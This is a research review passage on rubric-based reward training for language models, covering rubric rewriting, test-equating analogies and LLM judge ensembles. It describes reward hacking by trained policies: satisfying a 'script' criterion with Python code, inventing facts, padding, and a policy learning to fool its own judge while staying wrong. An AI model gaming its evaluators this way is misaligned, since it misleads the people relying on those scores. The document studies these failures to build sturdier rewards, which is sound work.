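On the hard part of HealthBench, the 4-billion-parameter policy earned 36.6% of the available points, compared with 27.8% for a policy trained on the physicians' rubrics alone. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 42.3% and 38.3%. Each figure comes from one run, and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the responses in both training and testing. If the policy learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, you could not tell from the test scores.

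Much of the gain may not come from changing the rubric. Ding and colleagues removed parts of the writer's reward in five further runs at the smaller size, including one in which the writer was not trained. All five scored between 29.1% and 34.5%, so even an untrained writer produced better results than the fixed physicians' rubrics. The run with the untrained writer still averaged four rubrics per answer, which makes the reward less noisy. Training also covered each prompt at most once, so no prompt was repeated with a new rubric.

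Ding and colleagues also compared their method with a version of OnlineRubrics, which scored only 8.0% at the smaller size but 37.7% at the larger. That version accumulated criteria, whereas the original discards its additions after each step, so these results are weak evidence about the original.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights to answer prompts and to write grading criteria. The policy writes eight responses, then reads them and proposes four sets of additional criteria. A frozen copy of the untrained model rejects invalid or redundant criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B scores the responses on the rest. The policy gets a higher reward for a set whose criteria pass the check, separate the responses, and rank them much as the other sets do. The program can add criteria from the set with the highest agreement to a memory that holds up to ten for that prompt, and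 it removes those that no longer separate the responses. The original rubric continues to apply throughout.

This study comes closest to isolating the effect of changing the rubric. In one baseline, a separate, frozen copy of the model wrote new criteria during training, so the rubric kept changing but the model writing it did not improve. The table shows HealthBench scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, averaged over three runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the test judge.

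| Original rubric written by | Criteria added during training by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B model | nobody | 38.9 |
| Untrained 8B model | a frozen 8B model | 39.5 |
| Experts | nobody | 41.8 |
| Untrained 8B model | GPT-4.1 | 42.3 |
| Untrained 8B model | the policy, trained as a writer | 45.1 |
| Experts | the policy, trained as a writer | 44.6 |

Who wrote the criteria mattered much more than whether they changed during training. Letting the frozen model add criteria raised the score by 0.6 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. Across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, this method raised scores by an average of 0.3 points with a policy of this size and 0.02 points with a 14-billion-parameter policy. Using experts' criteria from the start and keeping them fixed raised the HealthBench score by 2.9 points, and replacing the frozen model with GPT-4.1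 as the writer raised it by 2.7.

The trained writer did better still, but only when its reward favored criteria that separated the responses. Without that part of the reward, the score was 38.9, the same as with a fixed rubric.

People also compared the policies' answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which policy wrote them. They preferred the policy with the trained writer in 42% of cases and the policy with the frozen writer in 28%, and the rest were ties. The policy with the trained writer had its clearest advantages in conciseness and relevance, two of the qualities that declined when Mahmoud and colleagues trained on fixed rubrics.

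### Repairs based on a reference answer

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave the rubric writer a good answer to compare with the policy's. Before training, GPT-4.1 answered each of 9,000 prompts with the rubric in view, and two other models screened these reference answers. During training, a 72-billion-parameter model served as both judge and rubric writer. At each step, it compared the reference answer with the policy's highest-scoring response, chosen because it was the most likely to contain an exploit.

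If the response satisfies a criterion by a trick, the writer rewords the criterion or adds a constraint against the trick. Breaking any such constraint reduces the whole reward to zero, so the policy can't make up for it elsewhere. With $K$ criteria in total, the reward is

$$R = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\right)\prod_{k \in \text{constraints}} s_k$$

If there is no trick, the writer finds the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a new or sharper criterion. Either kind of change takes effect the next time the prompt comes up, about 94 steps later.

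This work has the best evidence on what happens late in training. Gemini 3 Pro compared each policy's answers with reference answers over 300 training steps. With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 35% at step 200 and 45% at step 300, averaged over three runs.

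The peak at step 100 came at about the time prompts began to repeat. That timing would be expected if exploitation needs repeated contact with the same rubric, but it may be a coincidence, because in the Rubric Dropout experiments the gold score began to fall before any prompt had repeated.

When the writer only sharpened criteria to reflect differences in quality, the win rate rose quickly, peaked around step 200 and then fell. When it only repaired exploits, the win rate stayed fairly steady but ended 23 points below the full method. Repairing exploits thus seems to protect against the decline, while most of the improvement comes from the sharper criteria.

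Two results suggest that a policy trained this way is not simply learning to imitate GPT-4.1. Its win rate against a different model, not used in training, also kept rising, from 30% to 69% between steps 100 and 300. Training the policy directly on the reference answers gave much lower scores on Arena-Hard.

The references, however, supply information that the original rubrics lacked. Li, Song and colleagues didn't test a fixed rubric written with the same references, which might have produced much of the gain. Their results without references suggest that rewriting is not useful in itself. On InfoBench, a test of following instructions, the version that only repaired exploits scored 82.9 when the rubric writer had a reference answer and 77.4 when it didn't. The fixed rubric scored 81.2, so repairs made without a reference were worse than none on that test, although they did help on Arena-Hard.

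They also criticize earlier methods for accumulating criteria without limit. This criticism doesn't apply to the published versions of OnlineRubrics, which discards the criteria it adds, or DR Tulu, which caps their number.

### One rubric through two rewrites

In one example from CARE, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but one criterion checked only whether the output was "a script." The policy answered with Python code. After comparing this with the reference answer, the writer added a constraint that the script must be for a broadcast, not a computer program.

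Suppose the user had supplied notes on the match, and the original rubric had three equally weighted criteria: the output is a script, it names both teams, and it gives the final score. The policy writes the four responses below, which all meet the original criteria. The first rewrite uses the constraint that CARE added. The second adds a criterion invented for this example, "describes at least three specific plays." GRPO advantages are in brackets.

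| Response | Original rubric | After the first rewrite | After the second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that prints the teams and the score | 1.0 (0) | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.70) |
| Broadcast made of stock phrases | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (+0.58) | 0.8 (+0.24) |
| Broadcast based on the user's notes | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (+0.58) | 1.0 (+0.73) |
| Broadcast with invented plays | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (+0.58) | 1.0 (+0.73) |

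Under the original rubric, all four responses tie, so the policy learns nothing. The first rewrite discourages the program but rewards all three broadcasts equally, including the empty one. The second rewrite scores the empty broadcast below the detailed ones. The empty broadcast still has a positive advantage, but only because the program lowers the average score. Once the policy stops writing programs, the empty broadcast's advantage drops to −1.41.

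The rubric gives full marks to a broadcast whether its plays come from the user's notes or are invented. The policy will improve if it is more inclined to use the notes, but if inventing plays is easier, it will exploit this new gap. Asking for three plays "from the user's notes" would close the gap, but the writer examines only one top-scoring response at a time. If that response were the accurate broadcast, the writer would have no reason to add those words.

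CARE's 300 steps covered the prompts about three times, which left time for only these two rewrites of most prompts' rubrics. Each rewrite applies to a single prompt, so the policy could keep inventing facts in response to other prompts until the writer had repaired their rubrics too.

### Looking for exploits before training

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) tries to find gaps in the rubric before the policy does. One language model plays several roles. As the attacker, it writes a response that should meet every criterion but fail the task. For example, the statement that Paris is the capital of France, a country in Asia, gets full marks if the rubric checks only the capital. A separate call without the rubric checks that the flaw is real and serious. The model then revises the rubric, and the method keeps the revision only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewer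 approves the new criteria. The process ends after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

The repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals. Describing possible flaws without writing a response raised accuracy to only 71.7%. The number of criteria hardly changed, rising from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

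Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.6% with the repaired rubrics and 30.2% with the originals. The rubrics stayed fixed during training, so this 3.4-point gain can't have come from changing them mid-training. OnlineRubrics gained somewhat less on the same measure, 2.4 points, although the two studies started from different rubrics.

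However, each training run lasted fewer than 50 updates, with 128 prompts per update and three passes through the data. In the CARE experiments, the fixed rubric's win rate started to fall only at about step 100. These shorter runs therefore show that repaired rubrics train better policies early on, but not that they prevent a later decline. None of them used a method that changes the rubric during training.

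Yang, Zhang and colleagues object that such methods adapt only to behavior the policy has already produced. That is true of OnlineRubrics, which requires every new criterion to come from an actual response. The objection applies less directly to EvoRubrics, whose rubric writer is given only the question, though it learns from how its rubrics score the policy's answers.

Reacting late need not be a serious problem either. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, worthless patterns spread quickly only after a few hundred rewards, so a patch after the first few could still be in time. But patching one prompt's rubric doesn't stop the policy from earning those rewards on other prompts, and with CARE's delay of 94 steps, even the prompt with the patched rubric doesn't benefit immediately.

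Hardening a rubric in advance has the opposite limitation, since it covers only the exploits that the attacker finds. *EvoRS* (2026) cites earlier findings that a reward can be accurate on a fixed set of responses but stop being informative as the policy changes. A rubric that survived every attack before training could therefore still fail against an exploit that the policy develops later. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary.

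### Change itself or better criteria

The most direct test would be to save the final rubrics from a run and train a new policy on them from the start. If the new policy did as well as the original, changing the rubric during training would have been unnecessary. The ablations for OnlineRubrics, *EvoRubrics*, *EvoRubric* and CARE do not include this test. Fan and Yoon ran it for MetaRubric, and revising the rubric during training worked better than using the finished rubric from the start, though only in single runs and with weights that also changed during training.

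If that result holds up, it is probably because different criteria distinguish between responses at different stages of training, just as different items suit different levels of ability in an adaptive test. The gain would then come from choosing informative criteria rather than from limiting exposure, so a changing rubric could improve training without providing the protection that exposure control is supposed to give.

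Most of the comparisons also use unequal amounts of judging. OnlineRubrics adds about eight criteria to each rubric, which could help simply by making the score less noisy. *EvoRubrics* needed at least twice as many judge calls per step as training on a fixed rubric and took 78% longer, while CARE took 41% longer per step. None of the three comparisons gave the fixed rubric the same extra judging, for example by scoring each response several times. *RubricArmor* comes closest to holding the number of criteria constant, but it makes all its changes before training.

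None of these studies tests rewording alone on a fixed schedule, which would be the closest counterpart to replacing a test item with an equivalent one. A developer could write several versions of each criterion before training, check that they have the same meaning, and switch between them every few steps. Two comparison runs, one using a single version throughout and one averaging the verdicts from all versions at every step, would show whether any benefit came from switching or just from less noisy scores.

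Rewording the rubric may do little to reduce loophole exposure, because it helps only if the judge accepts an exploit under some wordings and rejects it under others. A judge that often misses a reversal of meaning, as in the test on medical criteria, will probably make many of the same mistakes when only the wording changes.

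## Whether new criteria are valid and scores stay comparable

OnlineRubrics writes a criterion and rewards the policy for meeting it in the same training step. A testing program would first give a new item to many people without counting their answers toward their scores. Those answers show whether the item behaves like the rest of the test, and they supply the statistics used to keep scores comparable when the questions change.

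### Pretesting and calibration

*Pretesting* means putting new, unscored items into a live test. Prometric, a company that delivers exams, explains in *Reasons for Pretesting* that even a well-made item can perform unexpectedly with real candidates, and that the testing program needs statistics on the item to compare versions of the test.

*Calibration* turns the answers into estimates of difficulty and discrimination. *AutoIRT* (Sharpnack, Mulcaire and colleagues, 2024) reports that this usually takes hundreds of responses per item. While those responses are being collected, test takers answer questions that don't count toward their scores, and a program that pretests on a public practice test makes the items public.

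AutoIRT needs fewer responses because it also uses the content of the item, such as how common a word is. It works in a loop:

1. A general-purpose machine-learning model learns to predict correct answers from the test taker's estimated ability and the item's features.
2. For each item, the program finds the ordinary response curve closest to those predictions.
3. It uses the new curves to re-estimate everyone's ability, then repeats the loop.

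Sharpnack and colleagues tested the method on the two kinds of vocabulary question in the Duolingo practice test, treating a random half of the items as new. The table shows the correlation across items between the predicted and actual share of correct answers.

| Responses per new item | Missing words, AutoIRT | Missing words, ordinary calibration | Real words, AutoIRT | Real words, ordinary calibration |
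|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.742 | 0.683 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| 20 | 0.954 | 0.847 | 0.936 | 0.855 |
| 40 | 0.978 | 0.918 | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| 80 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.971 | 0.952 |

With 20 responses, AutoIRT did about as well as ordinary calibration with 40 to 80. The absolute values overstate how well both methods perform, because the evaluation included the established items as well as the new ones. An adaptive test also gives harder items to more able people, which produces some correlation even if the model treats all items as identical.

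Calibration can go out of date through *item drift*, a change in an item's difficulty or discrimination over time. Leaks are only one cause. Sharpnack and colleagues recalibrate the whole bank when the test's interface, its population or the available preparation materials change. Pretest statistics can also be inaccurate as soon as the items count toward scores. Testing programs sometimes use these statistics to put a new form on the score scale before anyone has taken it, which is called *pre-equating*. *An Investigation of Possible Causes for the Inadequacy of IRT Pre-equating* (Eignor and Stocking, 1986) examines why this worked poorly on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

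### Equating through anchor items

Two forms of a test are rarely equally hard, even when a testing program builds them carefully. *Equating* adjusts the scores for the difference. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) distinguishes equating from *scaling*, which sets up the reporting scale that equating maintains.

Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives an example with two 100-item forms. Group A averages 72 on the old form and Group B averages 77 on the new one. Group B might be abler, or the new form might be easier. The forms share 20 *anchor items*, which Group A answers correctly 65% of the time and Group B 75%. Group B therefore seems to be 10 percentage points abler and should have averaged about 82 on the old form. It averaged 77 on the new one, so the new form is about five points harder, and a 77 on it is worth about an 82 on the old form. (Kolen warns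 that this is a considerable simplification, and that a full equating method could even reverse the conclusion.)

The adjustment is accurate only if the anchor is sound. Suppose the 20 common items had leaked, and the leak accounts for six of Group B's ten extra percentage points on them. Group B's real advantage is then only four points, so it would have averaged 76 on the old form. Without the leak, it would have averaged 75.8 on the new one, so the forms are about equally hard. The program would still add five points to everyone's score, including those of people who never saw the leaked items.

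Anchor items must also cover the same mix of content as the whole test. If one group is better at algebra and the other at geometry, an anchor made mostly of algebra will make the first group look stronger overall than it is. Kolen stresses that equating corrects for differences in difficulty, not in content.

### What a rising reward means when the rubric changes

Rubric training needs no equating within one prompt and training step, because GRPO compares only responses that the judge has scored on the same criteria. But these comparisons don't show whether the policy is improving over time. Kolen considers a testing program that rescales its scores to average 50 on every test date, so the average can't show whether examinees are improving. GRPO advantages likewise average zero in every group. The raw reward does change, but after a rubric rewrite it may rise because the policy improved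 or because the criteria got easier.

Developers can measure a change in difficulty more easily than testing programs can. A testing program that gives both forms of a test to the same people doubles the testing time and introduces fatigue and practice effects. A judge can grade the same saved responses on the old rubric and the new one without those effects. Dixit and Hosseini did this when they split compound criteria, and they found shifts of up to 19 points.

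Many rewrites deliberately change what the rubric measures, and adjusting for difficulty can't then make the old and new scores interchangeable. For example, a new criterion might penalize padding when half of the saved responses are padded.

| Responses | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Concise | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Average of both | 0.65 | 0.525 |

The new rubric looks 0.125 harder. If the policy later writes only concise responses of the same quality, it will score 0.55 on the new rubric, which the adjustment converts to 0.675 on the old scale. Those responses would score 0.50 on the old rubric. The converted score suggests a small gain instead of a large loss because the two rubrics reward different things.

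### The fixed monitoring set

Tracking a trend over the whole run therefore requires a measure that doesn't change, with prompts kept out of training, a fixed rubric, and an evaluator that never supplies the reward. A fixed rubric still has gaps, so it also helps to compare some responses without a rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

The monitoring set stops being independent once it guides many decisions. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good rubric revisions, and each monitoring score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest-scoring revision will look about 2.8 points better than it is, on average, which is nearly as large as the biggest medical gain from Rubric Dropout. This happens even if nobody trains on the monitoring prompts. If the rubric writer also receives the monitoring results, it can copy the fixed rubric's preferences into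 the training criteria, and the policy will learn to satisfy the monitor.

The usual remedy is a second set that the developer uses only once, after all the choices are final. An overused monitoring set also needs replacing, like a leaked anchor item. Grading some responses with both the old and new sets before the switch preserves a link between their scores.

### How often generated criteria are wrong

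Generated criteria seem less reliable than criteria written by experts, so they need more checking. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses, each labeled with the response people preferred, and an expert-written rubric for each prompt. Seven models judged the pairs. They agreed with the human choice 47% to 60% of the time when they used rubrics they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time when they used the experts' rubrics. GPT-5.1's agreement, for instance, rose from 54.6% to 82.9%.

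In one pair, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The experts' rubric gives credit for asking for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge rejects the response that asks and accepts one that assumes a rate of 3%. A policy trained on that rubric would learn to invent missing facts.

Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched none of the experts'. Some of the unmatched criteria may still be valid. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because the pairs were deliberately hard, with many of the worse responses being longer, better formatted or more confident. Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four generated rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32. *RubricRAG* (2026)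 found that generated medical rubrics lacked the detailed clinical criteria of human-written ones, and that showing the model a few examples helped only modestly.

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues suggest that generated rubrics may be worse than having none. A study from Meta supports this, but in RubricBench all seven judges did better with their own rubrics than with none, by between 1.6 and 19 points.

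### Repairing generated rubrics

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, name four common faults in rubric criteria: leaving out important qualities, mixing several qualities, favoring the worse response, and repeating one another. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), tries to repair all four before the rubric is used.

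A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then writes criteria. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones. The program then removes overlapping criteria and any that favor responses from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over those from a stronger one (GPT-4o). It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

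Finally, RRD gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. The reason is clearest in a simplified case from the paper. Suppose $m$ criteria each favor the better response by an average margin $\mu$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the noise in any two. The chance that their total picks the wrong response is then at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

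The second fraction is the number of independent criteria the rubric is equivalent to. With a correlation of 0.2, ten criteria are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and twenty to 4.2, and the number never exceeds five however many are added. The formula also assumes that every criterion favors better responses, so a criterion that favors worse ones does more damage than a redundant one.

The table shows how often two judges picked the better response on JudgeBench and PPE. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and PPE has about 10,200 human preferences.

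| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

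Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Showing the rubric writer sample responses recovered at least most of the loss, and the repairs added another 5 to 9 points. GPT-4o scored 73.3% on JudgeBench with samples from both itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 62.3% with only its own. Gemini's responses may have contained correct answers that GPT-4o could not find by itself, in which case part of the gain comes from better information rather than better criteria.

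The filter for wrong direction could weaken a rubric's resistance to reward hacking by deleting criteria that discourage padding. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer caution or brevity where the stronger model offers neither, and they advise switching the filter off for such qualities.

Shen and colleagues also trained policies on the repaired rubrics, which stayed fixed during training. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose by 150% to 160% with RRD and by 10% to 20% with earlier kinds of rubric. They take this as a sign of a stronger, better-calibrated reward. But each policy's reward came from its own rubrics, so the percentages aren't on the same scale, and a stricter rubric leaves more room to improve.

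Outside benchmarks show a much smaller advantage for RRD. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, the score rose from 77.9 to 82.8 with RRD and to 79.2 with rubrics written from sample responses. On the hard part of HealthBench, it rose from 55.9 to 61.7 with RRD and to 59.3 with the sample-based rubrics. Scores on the same benchmark still aren't comparable across papers if the judge or the scoring rules differ. The model here scored 55.9 before training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy that Ding and colleagues trained scored 36.6 on the same part of HealthBench.

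### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

A sound criterion can still fail if the judge can't apply it. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that generated rubrics are consistent within one model but differ considerably between models, so a rubric that works with one judge may not work with another.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a rubric writer and a judge together. Their system, Rubric-ARM, learns from pairs of responses with a known preference. The writer sees only the prompt and produces a rubric, which the judge uses to choose a response. Both models earn reward when the choice matches the known preference. Because the writer never sees the responses, the rubric can't simply identify which one to pick.

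In each round, Rubric-ARM trains the judge with the rubric writer fixed, then the writer with the judge fixed, so that neither has to learn while the other is changing. It averaged 74.8 across a set of preference benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for Rubric-RM, whose writer and judge were trained separately. Rubric-RM learned only by imitating examples, so the difference combines the effects of joint training and reinforcement learning. Training the writer first in each round lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4.

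A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with Rubric-ARM's verdicts averaged 55.4 on tests of instruction following and general preference, up from 46.8 before training. Training with RM-R1, another reward model, raised the average to 52.3 instead. The known preferences hold the writer and judge to an outside standard, which the co-trained writers in the previous section had only in part. But Xu and colleagues did not measure whether a policy eventually learns to exploit the pair.

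### Replacing criteria faster than anyone can check them

Replacing criteria quickly gives the policy less time to exploit each one, but also leaves the developer less time to check whether it is any good. Writing rubrics with a model is no longer the slow part. Rubric-ARM writes rubrics and judges 100 pairs in 33.5 seconds, compared with 105 seconds for Rubric-RM. *RubricArmor* notes that expert rubrics are still expensive and hard to produce in large numbers.

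RRD tests each criterion on eight sample responses, so checking a rubric of 20 criteria takes at least 160 verdicts, as many as scoring eight training responses on the finished rubric. That is practical once per prompt, but repeating it at every step would at least double the judging. These tests also don't measure how often the judge accepts bad responses. If the true rate is about 20%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes around 250 bad responses with trustworthy verdicts. A policy that writes 16 responses per visit would have to visit the prompt at least 16 times to produce that many, but CARE's training run visited each prompt only about three times. If the verdicts came from a gold judge that costs 20 times as much as the training judge, as in the Rubric Dropout study, those 250 checks would cost as much as 5,000 by the training judge.

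Testing programs have to show an item to examinees to pretest it, but developers can grade saved responses on a new criterion without the policy learning from it, as long as the scores stay out of the reward. Developers could therefore check a reserve of criteria in advance without giving the policy a chance to exploit them. Checking similar criteria together would also reduce the number of verdicts needed for each one, much as AutoIRT uses data from other items.

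A reserve can't cover an exploit that nobody foresaw, and saved responses from an earlier policy may not contain it. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, hacking took a few hundred rewards, so a patch for a new exploit has to take effect before the policy has collected that many. Duolingo's practice test suggests a compromise. In the trials that Sharpnack and colleagues describe, Duolingo first ran the missing-word questions with calibration from a limited pilot, then recalibrated them after collecting more answers. A new criterion could similarly enter training after a brief check, with a small weight that grows as more checks accumulate, though the small weight would make the patch slower to work.

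## Using several judges, together or in turn

Changing the criteria doesn't remove the judge's own biases. A developer can bring in other judges instead, much as a testing program rotates item pools. This protects against reward hacking only if a response that gets an undeserved high score from one judge usually doesn't get one from the others.

### Averaging, voting and taking turns

Suppose three judges mark whether a response about the toddler's fever lists warning signs. Two accept the line "contact a doctor if you are worried" and the third rejects it. A developer can turn these verdicts into a reward in four ways:

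- *Averaging* gives the response two thirds of the credit.
- *Majority voting* gives it full credit, because more than half of the judges accepted it.
- *Unanimity* gives it none, because one judge rejected it. If the judges give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent is to use the lowest score.
- *Rotation* uses one judge at a time, in a fixed order or by random draw, so the response gets full credit or none depending on whose turn it is.

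Averaging, voting and unanimity need every judge to mark every response, so three judges cost about three times as much as one. Rotation costs about the same as a single judge.

Let $R_j$ be judge $j$'s score for a response and $K$ the number of judges. If training draws a judge $J$ at random, with equal chances, the expected reward and its variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_J] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j = \bar{R} \qquad \text{Var}[R_J] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} (R_j - \bar{R})^2$$

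Drawing one judge at random gives the same expected reward as averaging all the judges' scores. With scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, both methods give 0.6 on average, but the random draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.24. Over many steps, random rotation therefore favors the same kinds of response as averaging. If all three judges give a padded answer 0.9, it gets 0.9 under rotation too, so rotation can't remove an error that the judges share. If a trick fools only one of the three judges, it keeps a third of its reward on average under either method.

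A fixed order gives the same result if each turn is short, as with rotating rubric variants.

Under GRPO, all the responses to a prompt have to share one judge, just as they share one mask in Rubric Dropout. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of their scores, which keeps a judge whose scores range widely from counting more than one whose scores barely vary. In a plain average, the judge with the wider range would dominate. Rotation therefore corrects for differences in scale, although an ensemble can do the same by standardizing each judge's scores before averaging them.

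### Ensembles of reward models

The early evidence on ensembles comes from learned reward models, not LLM judges. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues but deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the training pairs in some runs.

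In one set of tests, a policy wrote up to 12,500 responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest score was kept. Two cautious rules, using the lowest of the five scores or using the average minus a penalty for disagreement, prevented any fall in the gold score. Plain averaging did not prevent the fall when the data contained wrong labels, because one model that badly overrates a response can still pull the average up.

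In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate the decline, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using real human preferences. They built some ensembles from reward models that shared one pretraining run and others from models pretrained separately. In a summarization test, a larger reward model rated the summaries chosen by a single reward model above the starting policy's in 85.3% of cases. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining, so the more varied models made a better ensemble.

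Even the more varied ensembles rewarded some shortcuts unanimously. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of those in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Because the five scores agreed, no way of combining them could have revealed these problems.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain mathematically when averaging should work. Write each model's score as

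$$r_j = r^* + b + e_j$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_j$ is an individual error that averages zero. If the models are independent draws with bounded scores, averaging $n$ of them shrinks the individual errors in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many models halve them. The shared error $b$ stays the same size however many models there are. The theorem proves that the gold score of the best policy for the ensemble approaches that of the best policy for $r^* + b$ at this rate. Only if $b$ is zero is that the policy the developer wanted.

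The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum of the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Randomly rotating through the same models gives the same expected reward and therefore the same optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments, so the size of $b$ for real judges has to come from other work.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

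Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much LLM judges' errors overlap. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three main data sets, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each set, each labeled by 100 people, and took the most common human label as correct.

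For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors across the items. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation and $k$ the number of judges, the number of *effective votes* is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Shen and colleagues used the same formula for overlapping criteria. It gives nine judges nine effective votes if their errors are unrelated and one if their errors are identical. In the first data set, the average correlation was 0.391, so the panel had $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or 2.18, effective votes. The other two sets gave 2.35 and 2.48. A separate task, in which the judges chose the better of two chatbot responses, gave 1.99.

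Adding more judges of the same kind would not have helped much. The five judges already had 1.96 effective votes, and the formula limits that number to $1/\bar\phi$, which is 2.6 here. Picking models from different companies also helped only a little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

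The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the first data set, against 71.8% for its best single member. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%, though a developer would need correct labels to know which judge was best. In a simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority was right about 94% of the time on the first set. Even when all nine real judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

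Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. A more serious limit is that the panel was choosing labels, and the correlations could be higher or lower when marking long responses against a rubric.

### Wrong answers that fool judges outside training

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested judges on answers from a policy trained to produce answers that one of them would accept, whereas no one had optimized Kohli's items to fool a judge. The policy, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school math problems and then judged its own answers without a reference answer. Zhou trained it to favor the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by using an answer format that gave it little room to reason.

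After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but accuracy was still about 0.20. This gap did not appear in a control run that rewarded correct answers instead.

The risk depends on how often the policy is wrong. If $a$ is its accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - am \le 1 - a$$

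A policy that is right 90% of the time can't produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points. When Zhou let the policy reason at length, its initial accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was about 9 points.

Zhou then had judges from two other families mark the answers. The table gives the results of one run on 1,319 test problems. The last two columns show how much more often each judge accepted correct answers than wrong ones, in percentage points. The rotation row is the average of the three judges' results.

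| Judge or rule | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after | Advantage of correct answers, before | Advantage of correct answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 31.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 20.7 | 5.1 |
| Random rotation of the three | 63.2% | 79.7% | 26.3 | 6.4 |
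| Unanimity of the three | 43.8% | 55.2% | 31.1 | 8.6 |

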